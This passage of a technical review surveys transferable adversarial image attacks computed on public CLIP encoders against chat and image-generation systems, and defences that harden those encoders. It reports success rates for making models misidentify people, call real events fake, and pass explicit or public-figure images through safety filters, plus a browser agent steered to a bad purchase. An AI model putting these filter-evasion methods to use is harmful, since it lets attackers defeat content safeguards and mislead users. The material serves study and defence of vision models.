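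It is also unclear why adding surrogates helped the plain cosine loss so much and ETU's loss not at all. Nobody has varied one factor at a time on the same encoders and images, so the separate effects of budget, loss and pool size are unknown. The most useful experiment on inheritance would compare two versions of one system, such as LLaVA trained once with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and once with a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION. Researchers could attack both versions with perturbations computed on OpenAI's encoder. The difference in success would show how much the inherited weights add, although the two encoders would still differ in their training data. Repeating the attack with perturbations computed on the LAION encoder would help correct for one version being easier to fool.

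## Tests on commercial systems

The makers of most commercial chat systems don't disclose which image encoder they use. Researchers have tested these systems by computing perturbations on public CLIP models, submitting the perturbed images and counting the wrong answers. The results measure how vulnerable a product was to these attacks at the time of the test, but they are much weaker evidence about where its encoder came from.

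### Honest answers about the wrong picture

The tests with the widest range of harms come from Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published in May. They wanted a lower bound on what an attacker can do, so they used ordinary PGD instead of designing a new attack. The attacker chooses a target *t*, which can be a picture or a phrase, and maximises

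$$\sum_{f\in E}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(t)\big)$$

where *E* is a set of public CLIP encoders. The perturbed image still looks like *x* to a person, but its vector is close to that of *t*. A chat system that perceives *t* then answers honestly about *t*, while the user believes that the answer is about *x*. Zhang and colleagues call this laundering because the attacker's claim acquires the system's authority. The attack doesn't persuade the system to break its rules, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help.

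An attacker with complete control over what a system perceives still cannot make it give every answer they want. For example, no picture would make a system with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when asked who died today. An attacker who also writes the question can get around this. In one demonstration, people saw a headline about a billionaire's death, but the image was altered so that Grok would perceive a photograph of Musk. When asked who this was, Grok correctly named the man it perceived, and its answer seemed to confirm a false rumour that Musk had died.

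The six chat models were Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which has public weights. The newest system in the study, an OpenAI image generator, dates from 21 April 2026. The budget was 8/255 except where noted.

### Success rates by harm

Two of the experiments tested several chat models. In one, Zhang and colleagues perturbed eight photographs of historical events, including the moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In the other, they perturbed photographs of ten celebrities towards one another, which gave 90 pairs, and asked who the person was. The table gives success rates in percent.

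| Model | Event called fake | Named the chosen celebrity | Failed to name the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | declined | declined |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declined | declined |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 22.2 | 84.4 |

The celebrity experiment is the more convincing of the two because it used every pair, and a model is unlikely to output the attacker's chosen name by chance. A model's failure to identify the real person is weaker evidence because the results don't include an error rate for the clean photographs. Attacks between people of the same gender succeeded more often, which suggests that a perturbation works better when it has less to change.

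Attacks on image generators had higher success rates, and these tests had better controls. Three generators refused to redraw any of ten sexually explicit pictures, but accepted 82% to 94% of 100 versions perturbed towards harmless toys. Two commercial detectors that had flagged the originals classified the perturbed versions as neutral. Grok's generator refuses some requests for pictures of women that it accepts for pictures of men, but it accepted such requests for 81% of 100 perturbed pictures of women. Google's generator refuses to depict public figures, but it accepted 86% of 100 perturbed photographs of them. Both generators had refused every request with an unperturbed photograph. In these tests the attacker only has to hide something from a filter, which is easier than making a model name a particular person.

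The evidence for other harms comes from single examples. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models described the drug as safe in pregnancy on all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it. All the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but switched to the cheaper watch after a perturbation made it resemble a Rolex. A similar attack on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, led it to recommend a toy watch made of sweets when choosing from a page of search results.

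Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target pictures for these demonstrations by hand, so the results don't measure how often an arbitrary pair would work. But an attacker can also choose pictures by hand, and can test an image privately before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard their rates as lower bounds.

### Perturbation size, text and screenshots

At 4/255, models almost never named the chosen celebrity, but at 16/255 they did so at rates well above those in the table. A budget of 4/255 was enough to reverse most models' preference for an Apple Watch over a Samsung watch. (The main text says most models, but a figure caption says all.) This may have needed a smaller perturbation because spoiling a comparison between two products doesn't require making the system recognise anything in particular.

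Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because these systems read text well. The drug photographs needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Perturbing the whole screenshot worked much better. For an article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki, five of the six models named Elon Musk on every attempt, although the text gave Ahn's name. The five included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which declined to identify people in the other tests. Asking what the article said still produced an answer about the right person.

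A long answer can also expose the attack. When asked about a perturbed image of a box of a common painkiller, Grok went on to name the attacker's target, an acne drug. Some perturbations are also visible, especially at high resolution.

Zhang and colleagues state that their images survive common kinds of degradation, and that a screenshot of any example in the paper is enough to mislead reverse image search. They report no success rates for screenshots, compression or resizing. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, by a different team also led by a Zhang, measures the effect of compression. Saving its perturbed images as JPEG files reduced the attack success rate from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 8.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That attack was untargeted and weak against both systems even before compression, so the figures may not apply to the stronger attacks.

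### What counts as a success

Published rates depend heavily on which answers the researchers count. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed a universal perturbation on one CLIP encoder, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION data, that was meant to make any picture look like a hen. Their loss works with changes in CLIP's vectors instead of the vectors themselves. It raises

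$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta)-f_I(x),\ f_T(t)-f_T(y)\big)$$

where $f_T$ is the text encoder, *t* the word "hen" and *y* the picture's own label. If all the training pictures have a blue tint, the tint affects both image vectors and largely cancels in the subtraction, so the perturbation doesn't have to compensate for it. The loss also lowers the similarity to the names of the other classes. Without that part, success against ordinary ImageNet classifiers fell from between 63% and 85%, depending on the design, to between 14% and 25%.

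Xu and colleagues added the pattern to 100 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255 and asked three chat models what each picture showed. They published the answers as percentages in October 2025.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52 | 34 | 16 |
| A hen and the real object | 28 | 30 | 38 |
| Both, with the hen described as an unnatural layer | 0 | 10 | 24 |
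| Only the real object | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Something else | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. Counting only answers that miss the real object gives 16% for GPT-4o. The broader count is reasonable if the attacker wants to add a false object, but not if the goal is to hide the real one.

They also submitted the pictures to four image search services. The rates were 84% on Baidu, 79% on JD, 68% on Taobao and 53% on Google, counting results that showed a hen, something like a hen or something from a similar category. Hens alone accounted for more than 40% on every service. Four older attacks with the same budget and target averaged between 7% and 13% across the search services and chat models, so a perturbation of this size doesn't produce hens by itself.

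*Grounding-Driven Attack* aims only to make descriptions wrong. It concentrates the perturbation on the parts of a picture that match its caption, moving their features away from the original. To score the attack, Zhang, Bai and colleagues give a judge model the clean picture and the caption that the target wrote for the perturbed one. The attack succeeds if the judge rejects the caption as a description of the clean picture. When they compared four judges on 100 captions, pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of them. They made no large comparison with human judgments. They also don't report how often the judge rejects captions of clean pictures, so some of the successes may be mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

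Perturbations computed on CLIP's ViT-L/14 alone had low success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reaching only about 20% when the perturbation budget doubled. At the original budget, using three CLIP encoders and random changes to the image raised the rates to 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini. The same version reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so OpenAI's newer model was no more resistant to this attack than GPT-4o. The study drew 1,000 images for its captioning tests.

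The attack treats its stated budget of 8/255 as an average across the image. Every pixel is allowed a fifth of that amount, or 1.6/255, and the rest of the total goes to the regions that match the caption. If those regions covered a fifth of the image and shared the rest equally, each value there could change by 33.6/255 (1.6 + 32). Real allocations are less extreme, and the attack's images score about as well as those from rival attacks on standard measures of image quality. Even so, some of its lead over methods that limit every pixel to the stated budget may come from making larger changes in the regions that match the caption.

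On other tasks, error rates on clean images matter considerably when judging an attack. GPT-4o answered 19.4% of questions about text in clean photographs wrongly, and 43.0% after the attack. Seven rival attacks produced error rates between 37.6% and 41.4%. Some of them barely affected captions, so almost any perturbation of this size may make small text harder to read. In a medical test, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 perturbed chest X-rays, but without its error rate on the clean ones, it is unclear how many of those errors the attack caused.

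In *Laundering AI Authority*, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers about historical events, and it may have counted correct remarks about the image file as false claims about history. In one published answer, ChatGPT calls the moon-landing picture "altered / synthetic", and Zhang and colleagues had altered it. In another of their tests, models given a clean and a perturbed picture together could identify the manipulated one from its visible noise. Perturbing the same historical photographs towards an unrelated phrase would show how many of the "fake" verdicts depend on the chosen target.

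### Systems released later in 2026

The newest models with published attack success rates are GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average targeted success rate of 66.7% across the five, using 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures for each model. The strongest earlier attack, MPCAttack, averaged 45.2%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack reached 55.7%, and neither of the two earlier attacks in the comparison exceeded 25.0%.

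These rates don't all measure transfer from CLIP alone. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026), MPCAttack normally uses three CLIP encoders together with DINOv2 and the small chat system InternVL3-1B. The other earlier attack, M-Attack-v2, normally uses only four CLIP encoders. If the October comparison kept these defaults, CLIP alone gave a rate of at most 25% on GPT-5.6 Luna.

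In the same May paper, two older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, succeeded on at most 0.1% of pictures with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7. The strict threshold for success can't explain this, because the average similarity to the target was below 0.05 and success required 0.8. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier attacks to their use of only the encoder's final layer, which it argues makes them overfit to the surrogate.

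*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) tested systems including Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a browser. The systems described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants. When an image of a bird was perturbed towards scissors, the descriptions shifted only towards metallic or scissor-like features. The paper presents five illustrative pairs and gives no success rate for them.

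One comparison from July suggests that newer models resist transferred attacks better. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 image-text pairs that the SGA attack had generated using ALBEF and asked small OpenAI models whether each image matched its caption. The attack succeeded on about 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but on 33% with GPT-5 Nano and 47% with GPT-5 Mini. However, SGA also changes the caption, so a model could count as fooled even when it correctly says the new caption doesn't fit.

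### Whether a closed system contains CLIP

How easily a system is fooled is an unreliable guide to its components, as the results in *Grounding-Driven Attack* for open systems with known encoders show. Xu and colleagues make this kind of inference when they suggest that Baidu's search may have been the easiest to fool because its encoder resembles CLIP's. All the rates below are for captions, with perturbations computed on OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

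| Target | Image encoder | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own Vision Transformer | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | 12.4% |

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA differ by 44 points even though they share an encoder. LLaVA and InternVL3 differ by only 14, with different encoders. A closed product could therefore have a rate of 40% with or without a CLIP encoder. A low rate doesn't rule out CLIP either, since the product may resize or compress pictures before encoding them.

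Keeping the target fixed and changing the surrogate is more informative. On LLaVA, the rate fell from 55.4% with the matching encoder to 36.6% with CLIP's ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. If one CLIP encoder produced a similar peak on a closed system, that would be some evidence that the system contains it, especially if another encoder of the same size and design did much worse. The three main studies made no such comparison on closed chat systems. Their most successful attacks on these systems mostly used several CLIP encoders at once, so the results don't show how much each encoder contributed.

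Similar training may also cause transfer, as the non-robust features hypothesis predicts, and X-Transfer's results on open chat systems show that an attacker does not need the target's exact encoder. The surrogate does not have to be a CLIP model. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* reported attack success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o with perturbations computed on ALBEF. The paper scored success by how well CLIP matched the captions to the images.

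The target does not need to have learned from captions either. Xu and colleagues tested their hen pattern on standard ImageNet classifiers, which learned from class labels and contain no CLIP weights. At 32/255, the classifiers chose "hen" out of a thousand classes for 69.7% of pictures on average. With SigLIP as the surrogate, the average was 51.5%. Targeted attacks made on CLIP with a large budget therefore often transfer to models that are not built from it.

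The perturbation may also contain a faint picture of its target, which any good vision system could recognise. When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and matched it to the sentence "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk appeared, along with fragments of the words. Grok used the result to generate a photograph of Musk smoking. GPT-4o's descriptions of the hen as a layer over the picture also suggest that the perturbation contained a visible image. In those cases the system recognised something that was in the picture, and its only possible mistake was to treat the overlay as part of the scene.

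However, people mostly don't notice the overlay. Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial attacks judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of the pictures that Xu and colleagues had perturbed at 16/255. The experiment with random noise also didn't have to preserve an existing photograph, so it may exaggerate how much a perturbation of 8/255 depicts. One could test this explanation without knowing anything about the encoder by adding such perturbations to a plain grey background and asking both people and closed systems what they see.

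A commercial product may also contain several vision models. When the image generators accepted a perturbed photograph of a celebrity, most of the pictures that Zhang and colleagues checked still showed the celebrity, not the stranger the attacker had used as the target. They infer that the attack fooled the component that screens requests but not the one that generates images. If so, the screening component could be derived from CLIP even if the product's main model is unrelated to it, and testing the whole product doesn't distinguish between them.

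## Defences for models built on CLIP

The publisher of an encoder can harden it before anyone builds on it, and developers who build on it can harden their own copies. Hardening by the publisher is attractive because one set of weights could protect many products. Its value depends on how large a perturbation the encoder can resist, and on whether it remains resistant after developers adapt it.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of the public encoder

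Most attempts to harden CLIP use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on perturbed images. The training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, in which PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss on each batch of images under the current weights θ. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, and the next batch's perturbations are computed on the new weights. To save time, the methods below use only two PGD steps per batch in training.

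Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA, in 2023. It trains on labelled images, using the ordinary classification loss against sentences such as "a photo of a dog". FARE, by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. Its attack moves the perturbed image's vector as far as possible from the clean image's, and training reduces that distance. Two later methods extend TeCoA. PMG-AFT penalises class probabilities that differ from the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR penalises changes in the image regions that match the class name.

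Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that training on class labels is a poor substitute for CLIP's original training, because it matches many different pictures to a single sentence. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues the original training on perturbed images, using CLIP's contrastive loss and a million image-text pairs from LAION while keeping the text encoder frozen. PGD computes the perturbations for a whole batch together, since each image's loss also depends on the other images in the batch.

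A fuller version adds two penalties. One compares probabilities over the captions in the batch. The other compares image vectors, scaled to length 1:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\|X_\theta^{\text{adv}}-X_{0}^{\text{adv}}\|_F+\|X_\theta^{\text{adv}}-X_\theta^{\text{clean}}\|_F\Big]$$

Each *X* is a matrix with one image vector per row, *N* is the number of images, and the subscript 0 marks the original CLIP. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The first term limits how far the new encoder departs from the original on perturbed images, and the second keeps the perturbed vectors close to the clean ones. In the ablation, the penalty on probabilities mainly improved robustness, while the penalty on vectors mainly preserved clean accuracy.

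### Accuracy at and above the training budget

Xing and colleagues applied all these methods to CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a training budget of 1/255, then attacked each hardened encoder using its own gradients. The table gives the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, averaged over 14 classification datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
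| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 20.97 | 3.42 | 0.14 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 | 16.57 | 2.49 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 | 17.00 | 2.26 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 34.94 | 19.01 | 4.15 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 | 20.35 | 3.98 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, AdvFLYP with both penalties reduces the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 32% and lowers clean accuracy by six points. The success rate rises to 64% at a budget of 2/255 and 93% at 4/255. Xing and colleagues did not test budgets of 8/255 or more, which most of the transfer attacks on derivatives and commercial systems used.

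These figures are for an attacker who has the hardened weights. Perturbations computed on the original CLIP would probably do less harm to a hardened encoder, but the study does not measure this. Once the publisher releases the new weights, attackers can download them and compute perturbations on them instead. The hardened encoder might also be a better surrogate than the original, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found that perturbations from moderately resistant classifiers transfer better than those from ordinary ones.

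The averages hide large differences between subjects. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the accuracy of the best version of AdvFLYP fell from 84.4% to 72.5% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but from 48.1% to 24.6% on car models. A product that has to distinguish similar things is likely to get less protection than the average.

Most of AdvFLYP's advantage seems to come from its captions rather than its web pictures. Xing and colleagues also trained on ImageNet's pictures with captions written by a small vision-language model. Accuracy at 1/255 was 36.9%, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT on the same pictures with class labels and 37.7% for AdvFLYP on web data. The captions account for about four fifths of AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT. The contrastive loss alone did not help, giving 31.2% with class labels instead of captions, slightly worse than TeCoA.

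### Richer descriptions of each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, still use labelled images but describe each class in several ways. They found that perturbations computed against "A photo of a {label}" always lowered an image's similarity to that sentence, but often did not lower its similarity to fuller descriptions. In a test on six kinds of animal, a score based on descriptions from a language model fell for only 64.8% of the images. An encoder trained on such perturbations could therefore still be vulnerable to perturbations computed against other wordings.

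Their method, SAFT, asks a language model what each class looks like and keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name in CLIP's text space. This filter is meant to remove false descriptions, such as a dog with wings. PGD then lowers the image's average similarity to all five,

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),f_T(t_k)\big)$$

and fine-tuning raises it again. In practice SAFT applies this idea on top of the loss from TGA-ZSR.

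After training on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy under PGD on 15 other datasets, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Clean accuracy was about 55% for both. Under AutoAttack, SAFT's lead was smaller, with 30.1% against 28.9%.

This lead may be unreliable because Zhang and colleagues chose the number of descriptions by comparing accuracy on four datasets, three of which also count towards the results above. Average robust accuracy on the four datasets was 53.2% with five descriptions, but 45.4% with four and 48.6% with six. TGA-ZSR averages 47.1% on the same datasets, which is higher than SAFT's average with half of the ten settings that Zhang and colleagues tried.

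The AutoAttack results are also puzzling, because AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, yet TGA-ZSR scored 49.0% on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack and 47.9% under PGD. When Xing and colleagues trained the same defence on ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 37.9% under PGD to 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop this large usually means that a defence makes gradients misleading without removing the weakness. The different training data may explain the conflict, but until someone resolves it, SAFT's robustness is uncertain because SAFT uses the same loss.

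SAFT's results also depend on the training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch on ImageNet, a version of SAFT with descriptions based on both pictures and text reached 63.7% clean accuracy and 31.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 55.0% and 32.8% for PMG-AFT. In this setting, SAFT improved clean accuracy over PMG-AFT but did not improve robustness.

Many chat systems use CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder, so the results for it matter more for them. On this encoder, SAFT averaged 53.5% accuracy under PGD and FARE averaged 43.5%. For three datasets, SAFT's published accuracy under attack is identical to its clean accuracy, which is almost certainly a copying error. Over the other twelve, SAFT still leads by 49.0% to 37.9%.

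### An ordinary CLIP model as teacher

Fu and colleagues measured what they call proxy adversarial robustness and use it in a defence named HPT-GPD. The defence relies on distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). An ordinary CLIP model of another architecture often answers correctly on pictures that fool the student, so it can serve as the teacher without first being hardened against attacks.

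The teacher's resistance limits what the student can learn from it, because the teacher's own answers may be wrong for perturbations that transfer well, such as those of PRM or X-Transfer. Learning the teacher's answers on perturbed pictures can also reduce the student's clean accuracy, as other forms of adversarial fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that CLIP's original training produced.

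### Whether derivatives inherit the robustness

A classifier with a linear head on a frozen encoder has the best chance of inheriting the encoder's robustness. The theorems of Nern and colleagues imply that adversarial fine-tuning helps every such head, for any task, if it reduces the largest feature shift that an attacker can cause.

Xing and colleagues measured how far attacks turned CLIP's image vectors, averaged over 256 ImageNet pictures. The average was 0.586 radians (about 34 degrees) for the original CLIP and about 6 degrees with AdvFLYP and both penalties. The 6-degree average is close to the limit in the invented example of a dog and a cat, but that limit applies to the worst case for each picture, not to an average.

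Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP's encoder with hardened ones for image-text retrieval. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, text retrieval recall on COCO was 43.3% with SAFT's encoder and 41.6% with TGA-ZSR's. They do not give the cut-off, but it is assumed here to be recall at 1, the share of images for which the right caption ranked first. They also give no figures for the original CLIP or for clean images, so the comparison doesn't show how much robustness the replacement added or how much it reduced ordinary performance. Retrieval is also one of CLIP's own tasks, so this is a weak test of whether models built on CLIP inherit the robustness of a hardened encoder.

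LLaVA and DenseCLIP are harder to defend because they use features for individual patches or locations, while TeCoA, FARE, AdvFLYP and SAFT all apply their losses to the final image vector. Making that vector more stable may also stabilise the patch features from which the network computes it, but the losses do not require this. PRM and VEAttack target patch features directly, so an encoder that resists attacks on classification may not resist them.

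FARE aims to make large vision-language models robust, and its high clean accuracy is an advantage in these models. LLaVA's connector was trained on the original CLIP's features, so the more a hardened encoder changes those features on clean images, the more likely the builder is to have to retrain the connector. TeCoA is more robust than FARE but lowers CLIP's clean accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 2.6 for FARE, so it may be a worse replacement in an existing product.

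Ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a robust encoder's robustness. In a CIFAR-10 test by Nern and colleagues, it removed nearly all of the robustness, although the encoder was not CLIP. The publisher of an encoder therefore can't promise that a model built from it will stay robust if the builder changes the encoder's weights.

### Hardening the encoder during fine-tuning

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* presents Gen-AF, a defence for builders. Gen-AF assumes that the attacker can download the parent encoder but does not know the builder's task.

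Before proposing it, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* tried simpler remedies on classifiers of traffic signs built from ResNet-18 encoders. None was satisfactory:

- Noise, blur, compression and sixteen other ways of degrading the input left AdvEncoder with a success rate above 40%, even at their strongest settings. Some of them badly damaged clean accuracy at the weakest.
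- Adversarial training of the new head alone left average success rates above 50%, because the attacker still had the exact weights of almost the whole model.
- Pruning, which deletes the less important weights, made little difference to the attacks until it had removed 60% of them, and by then clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%.
- Distilling the encoder into a new one also left average success rates above 50%.

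Gen-AF therefore changes the encoder itself, in two stages. The first adds robustness and the second tries to recover clean accuracy.

1. Compute a PGD perturbation for every training image.
2. Train the encoder and head on the perturbed images, with a much lower learning rate for the encoder. This is the precaution that DenseCLIP's builders took to preserve CLIP's features.
3. During this training, add a penalty if an image's nearest neighbours in feature space change under attack. The penalty uses the same neighbour shares that AdvCLIP's patch disrupts.
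4. Alter the weights of one layer at a time by a small amount, and measure how much the loss on perturbed images can rise.
5. Freeze the layers where it rises most, and fine-tune the few least sensitive layers on clean images.

To address the problem exposed by Nern and colleagues' result, the fourth and fifth steps allow ordinary fine-tuning only where it is least likely to undo the robustness.

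The main tests used five universal attacks, including AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's perturbation. Across six downstream datasets and ten kinds of encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 78% under AdvEncoder and 75% under Ban and Dong's attack. Some results were far below these averages. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under Ban and Dong's attack was 86.1% with one encoder but 14.2% with another.

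The absolute figures should be read with caution. On a set of animal photographs, Gen-AF's models averaged 85.6% under AdvEncoder, while ordinary models built from the same encoders averaged 80.0% on clean pictures. A defended model under attack would not normally be more accurate than an ordinary model on clean pictures. The extra training may have fitted Gen-AF's models better to the task, or the two tests may have differed in some other way.

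A later paper, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026), reports a less favourable trade-off, with Gen-AF raising accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowering clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Gen-AF also has to be repeated for every new task.

### Combining three encoders

Lei and colleagues propose ZePAD, which is meant to avoid both costs. It replaces the single encoder in a classifier with three.

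1. Take the public encoder that the product would have used and a second public encoder trained by another method. Adversarially fine-tune both, with a penalty on changed neighbours like Gen-AF's.
2. Train a third encoder on the builder's own clean pictures.
3. Train a separate classification head for each encoder.
4. When a picture arrives, run all three classifiers and weight each one's prediction by its confidence.

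If *m* is the highest class probability that a classifier gives, its confidence is

$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

and its weight is *c* divided by the sum for all three. Suppose the highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The first classifier then gets about 70% of the weight, whereas weighting by the probabilities alone would give it 45%. Lei and colleagues expect the third encoder to be the most confident on clean pictures and the two hardened encoders to be more confident on perturbed ones. Their measurements of confidence support this, and the differences also allow ZePAD to flag perturbed pictures. On CIFAR-10 its detection accuracy averaged 82.5%.

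The table gives average accuracy in percent for eleven ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is AdvEncoder at 10/255. ZePAD's encoders were fine-tuned on the dataset used for the test, except in the last two columns, which used CIFAR-10.

| Test dataset | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, attacked | ZePAD, clean | ZePAD, attacked | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10, clean | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10, attacked |
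|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.6 | 52.0 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 73.2 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 | 17.2 | 94.5 | 74.9 | 83.3 | 55.0 |
| House numbers | 66.4 | 13.1 | 94.6 | 87.0 | 77.1 | 59.5 |

ZePAD greatly improved accuracy under this attack, even on datasets that its adversarial fine-tuning had not used. Its large gains on clean pictures probably have less to do with defence, because ZePAD includes a new encoder trained on the builder's own data, while the ordinary model seems to be the public encoder with a new head. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders* reports an average accuracy of 93.0% on clean pictures of house numbers for ordinary models built on ten of the same eleven kinds of encoder. Against that baseline, ZePAD's gain on house numbers would be less than two points instead of 28.

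Much of ZePAD's robustness comes from adding encoders that the attack did not target. In an ablation on animal photographs, the ordinary model scored 35.5% under attack and the complete ZePAD scored 74.7%. Combining the three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning gave 59.4%, about three fifths of the improvement. The perturbation was made for one encoder, so the other two could outweigh its effect.

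An attacker who knows about ZePAD could compute a perturbation on both public encoders, or on a pool of encoders as X-Transfer does, and hope that it also transfers to the private one. The second encoder is public, and in most of the tests it was trained with the same method, BYOL. Fu and colleagues' ordinary ensemble of two CLIP models offered little protection, so variety among encoders is not enough by itself.

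ZePAD would also need changes before it could protect most derivatives of CLIP. It combines class probabilities, which LLaVA does not produce, and few builders have enough data to train a private encoder that approaches CLIP's quality. Running three large encoders would also take a lot of compute. The main results for ZePAD and Gen-AF come from encoders trained without captions, so the defences' success rates may not carry over to CLIP.

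### Attacks outside the training conditions

A defence that changes a model's weights needs to be tested by attacking the hardened model through its own gradients, as Xing and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. Their attacks maximise a classification loss, but an attacker targeting an unknown model built on CLIP would more likely use a feature-level loss. The builder of a detector or a chat system needs to know how the encoder's patch features respond to a feature-level attack.

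The main tests of Gen-AF have a different limitation, since all five attacks are universal. A defence that stops universal perturbations could still fail against perturbations computed separately for each image. Downstream Transfer Attack, which uses per-image perturbations, did far more damage to fully fine-tuned DINO classifiers than Ban and Dong's universal perturbation. An attacker who knows the defence could also apply Gen-AF to a copy of the public encoder, using pictures similar to the builder's, and compute perturbations on the resulting encoder.

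Training against one kind of perturbation doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Adversarial fine-tuning at 1/255 covers changes of at most one unit to each colour value. On a 224 by 224 image, the largest such perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.52 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker limited only by this length could concentrate the whole change in a square of 39 by 39 pixels, the size of AdvCLIP's patch. Each value there could then change by 5.7/255, well outside the range used in training. A real patch has no such limit on length. Robust accuracies at 1/255 don't measure resistance to either attack.

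### What publishers and builders can each do

Publishers are best placed to reduce the feature shift in the encoder, since every model that uses the frozen encoder would benefit. They can also state the perturbation size used in training, the loss in clean accuracy and the attacks they tested, so that builders don't mistake resistance to perturbations of 1/255 for general robustness. They can't measure how much a perturbation harms a product, because that depends on the head, the connector and the task.

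Releasing a corrected encoder does not fix the copies already in use. Each derivative contains its own copy of the weights, which its builder has to replace. If the encoder was frozen, the builder may need only to retrain the head or connector and repeat the tests. With LoRA, the update *BA* was learned for the old weights *W* and may not suit the new ones. A builder who fully fine-tuned the encoder has to repeat the fine-tuning from the corrected version. Attackers still have access to the old weights and can keep using them against products that have not been updated.

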